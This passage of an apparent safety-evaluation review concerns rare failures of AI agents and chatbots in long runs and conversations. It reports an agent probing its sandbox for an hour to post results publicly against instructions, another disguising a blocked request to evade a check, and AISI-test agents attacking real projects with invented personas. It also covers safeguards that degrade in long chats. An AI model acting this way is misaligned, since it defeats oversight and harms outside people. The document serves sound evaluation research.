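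To test long contexts more directly, Raju and colleagues put the necessary files into a 64,000-token prompt with other code from the same program and asked for the complete repair in one answer. GPT-5-nano, which had solved 31 of 100 tasks as an agent, solved none. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. Many answers gave the wrong line numbers or included changes to files that didn't exist. Besides the difference in length, the single-answer test didn't let the models run their code and correct mistakes, as an agent can. With 100 tasks, the result puts GPT-5-nano's success rate below about 3%, but the test didn't measure rare harmful actions.

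### Searching for harm from ordinary instructions

Researchers can also find unusual failures by searching for the instructions that cause them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that does this for computer-use agents, which control a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. (This is a different team from the Jones and colleagues who forecast the riskiest query.) The instructions must be harmless and realistic, and nothing on the computer may try to trick the agent.

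AutoElicit starts with an ordinary task from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and changes the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely, for example by leaving a limit unstated. The agent carries out the instruction, and another model checks the record of the run for harm. If it finds none, AutoElicit uses the record to revise the wording and tries again, up to ten times. Other models reject any wording that is unrealistic or asks for the harm directly.

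In one case, the task was to create a user account with restricted access. The agent switched on password login for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. Jones, Zhang and colleagues count only harmful steps that the agent took deliberately, usually because it misread what the user wanted. They exclude slips such as clicking the wrong button.

AutoElicit began with 361 pairs of a possible harm and a changed instruction, based on 66 tasks. The table gives the share of these pairs for which it found harmful behaviour when GPT-5 revised the instructions.

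| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the harm was high or critical in about one combination in ten. These figures rely on an automatic judge. Three researchers checked a sample of the runs it had flagged and confirmed 79.5% of them. If that share applied to all of Haiku's results, the yield on operating-system tasks would be about 58% instead of 72.5%. The judge rarely missed harm. The researchers also checked 50 runs it had labelled harmless and agreed with 98% of those labels.

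The yield measures how often the search succeeds, not how often harm occurs in use. To estimate the rate of harm in use, a tester would also need to know how often real users write such instructions. Importance sampling requires the same information, and there is no obvious way to assign a probability to a realistic instruction.

Some of the successes may also come from repeated attempts instead of better wording. For Haiku and Operator, Jones, Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks that had produced no harm in five runs with the original instruction. Five harmless runs are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45%. A task with a true harm rate of 10% would pass this check 59% of the time. Even if the new wording had no effect, that task would then have a 65% chance of producing harm at least once in ten further runs.

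The best evidence that wording matters comes from their test of transfer between models. They took 117 instructions that people had confirmed caused harm in Claude 4.5 Haiku or Opus, and had seven other agents try each one three times. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent, so the average rate per attempt was at least 12% for the most resistant agent and 18% for the least resistant. Instructions found with Opus transferred better than those found with Haiku. However, three attempts reveal little about any single instruction, because one that caused no harm in three attempts could still cause harm up to 63% of the time.

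Jones, Zhang and colleagues compare agents and types of task but report no comparison across context lengths. Their 117 instructions would be a good starting point for one. A tester could give an agent the same instruction at the start of a session and again after hours of unrelated work, with the files and settings in the same state. For harm rates of 12% or more, a few hundred runs at each length would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

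## Reports on agents and chatbots in use

Simulated runs cover a few invented tasks, so developers discover some failures only when people give a model longer or less predictable work. Reports of these failures mostly concern long runs and long conversations. Few include a failure rate, so it is often unclear whether a failure was rare or just absent from earlier tests.

### OpenAI's long-running model

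OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

One of these actions came during an exercise based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the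 method and later used it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When an automated check blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the next one and stated that this was to avoid the check. OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence isn't. A system that approves actions one at a time can therefore miss the problem, as can a judge that reads a long text in separate pieces.

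The contest case shows how a short test could miss a failure even if the model's behaviour never changed. Suppose a model starts looking for a way out as soon as the sandbox blocks it, and has a 2% chance per minute of finding one. It would succeed in about 10% of five-minute tests and 70% of one-hour tests. A tester who counted attempts instead of successes would see the problem at both lengths, if the short test contained a barrier and a reason to cross it. OpenAI doesn't say whether its earlier tests were too short or had no barrier. It also compares the new model with older ones, not with the same model on shorter tasks, so the extra persistence may come from the new model rather than from longer tasks.

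OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures. It argues that a test should match real use in the kind and length of run, and reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This fits the idea that early instructions lose influence as the context grows, but OpenAI published no measurements that rule out other explanations. A new monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has checked it.

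Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The same command could do serious damage on a machine running important work.

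OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell how reassuring this is. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs without an incident would give an upper bound of 1% on the incident rate, and 30,000 would give 0.01%.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI had reported a related problem with ChatGPT a year earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI said this happens because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The statement does not give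 a failure rate or the length at which the problem begins.

For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI tested its models on long conversations based on realistic situations, chosen because a model was likely to fail in them. It estimates that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test, and that the newest version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic.

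The relevant conversations are hard to measure in ordinary traffic because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of other messages would raise about two false alarms for every real case. Rating the model's responses is also difficult, as clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71–77% of the time.

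In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported that an update had further improved safe responses in long single conversations, by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In these tests, something the user said earlier makes a later, ordinary-looking request dangerous, so a short test containing only the later request would miss the danger.

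None of these statements compares the same requests with and without a long history, but Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) come much closer to doing so in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 extracts, most of them about 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm after delusional conversations with chatbots. They then had newer models reply to each of the user's messages in turn. The models always saw the original conversation and never their own earlier replies. When the researchers added 350 more messages from the same conversation before the extracts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

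Chatbots may behave worse in longer conversations partly because those conversations contain more examples of a chatbot behaving badly. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages and still found an effect. Each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about the same amount. Longer conversations also contain more of what the user said, so the effect isn't due to length alone.

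A longer history had no clear effect on replies that actively help with harm, the closest thing to a rare output in this study. However, such replies made up less than 1% of the total in the GPT-5.4 models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The judge's accuracy against human labels was also only 77.9%. The study therefore gives good evidence that a longer history can make some common failures more frequent, at least in conversations like the ones these 18 people had.

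Scripted conversations allow more control than real ones. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a scripted conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. According to the news site 404 Media, the study compared the models' behaviour at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the study with showing that accumulated context affects models differently, but criticises its small number of models and loosely controlled script. If context affects models differently, their ranking in short conversations may not hold in long ones.

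A safe first answer also does not guarantee safe later ones when a user keeps pressing for harmful help, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026). The paper does not attribute the decline in safety to the number of turns alone. Researchers can't ethically run the equivalent experiment on people prone to delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) instead analyses the order of events in 19 users' chats and finds that users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

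### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do before their public release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

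Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. The rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten separate failures would, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

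The 8% applies to AISI's test conditions, not to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents access to the internet. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay off outside systems. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

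The agents worked over many steps, but AISI's report doesn't relate the actions to context length. AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI is now checking older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until it has finished, the absence of such reports from earlier tests is weak evidence that the behaviour is new.

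### Replaying real conversations

Replaying a sample of past conversations with a new model gives a rate of failure in ordinary use, which incidents don't. Williams and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, analysing the releases before GPT-5.4 retrospectively. The method counts behaviour that appears in the sample, whereas forecasts based on extreme value theory extrapolate beyond it. The table compares some of their predictions for GPT-5.4 with the rates they measured after release, per 100,000 replies.

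| Behaviour | Previous model | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, but missed a roughly 2.5-fold rise in encouraging emotional reliance. Each replay produces only one new reply, so it can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over many turns. Emotional reliance seems especially likely to develop this way. But Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

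OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A serious failure could easily be rarer than that. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to 1% of the messages that contain signs of suicidal thoughts, those answers would make up one in 200,000 messages.

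The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They therefore treat this as the lowest rate at which they can expect to find something new.

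Williams and colleagues do not report the range of context lengths in their sample or how the error changed with length. Ordinary chats can be short. Of the roughly 100,000 public WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, around 67% had no more than two user messages. By the 3/*n* rule, a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of this size. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the other kinds.

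Sorting the replayed conversations by length would show whether the rates hold in long conversations, but only for fairly common behaviour. Suppose 1% of 700,000 conversations were very long. A behaviour with an overall rate of 35 in 100,000 would appear two or three times in those 7,000 conversations if length had no effect, and about 25 times if length raised the rate tenfold. That difference would be easy to see. For a behaviour with an overall rate of one in 200,000, even a tenfold rise would probably produce no cases.

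Agent runs are the more important case for long contexts and the harder one to replay. A typical run can include hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated them on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tool results. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the program's code from that time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. To check realism, they asked a further model to pick the real run from a pair. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

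The study used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 repeated the last part of its own runs with simulated tools, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the original ones. This supports using simulated tools, but it doesn't test whether old runs predict a new model's behaviour. The study also gives predictions for GPT-5.5, but there is no published comparison with that model's behaviour in use. If a behaviour never appeared in 120,000 replays, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 40,000.

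### Length, difficulty and permissions

Calculating an incident's rate requires knowing how many runs could have produced it. OpenAI doesn't give this number for its long-running model. AISI does, but neither report gives the context length at which each event occurred. That length can't be determined from how long a run lasted.

Incidents also become public because something went badly wrong, and Moore and colleagues' results suggest how much this selection can matter. They chose conversations for their harmful content, and 86.2% of the original chatbot replies in the relevant extracts were delusional. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when they ran it again on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3%. They expected a fall because of how they had chosen the conversations, though the rerun also lacked features of the original ChatGPT service, such as memory of other conversations,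 which may have contributed.

Even a reliable comparison of long and short runs in use could be misleading, because people give agents harder tasks and wider permissions for long work. Suppose agents with narrow permissions do harm in 0.01% of runs and agents with wide permissions in 1%, whatever the length. If 10% of short runs and 80% of long runs have wide permissions, the overall rates are about 0.11% and 0.80%, so long runs look about seven times as dangerous even though length has no effect. Task difficulty could distort the comparison in the same way, since AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards breaking rules. The comparison could also understate the risk of long runs, because one harmful command among hundreds is easier to overlook and may go unreported.

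A matched comparison would change only the earlier history and keep the task, the permissions and the latest events the same. OpenAI could try this by replaying the end of each recorded Codex run with and without the beginning. Some of the removed text would contain instructions or permissions that determine whether an action is acceptable, so the shortened runs would have to restate them.
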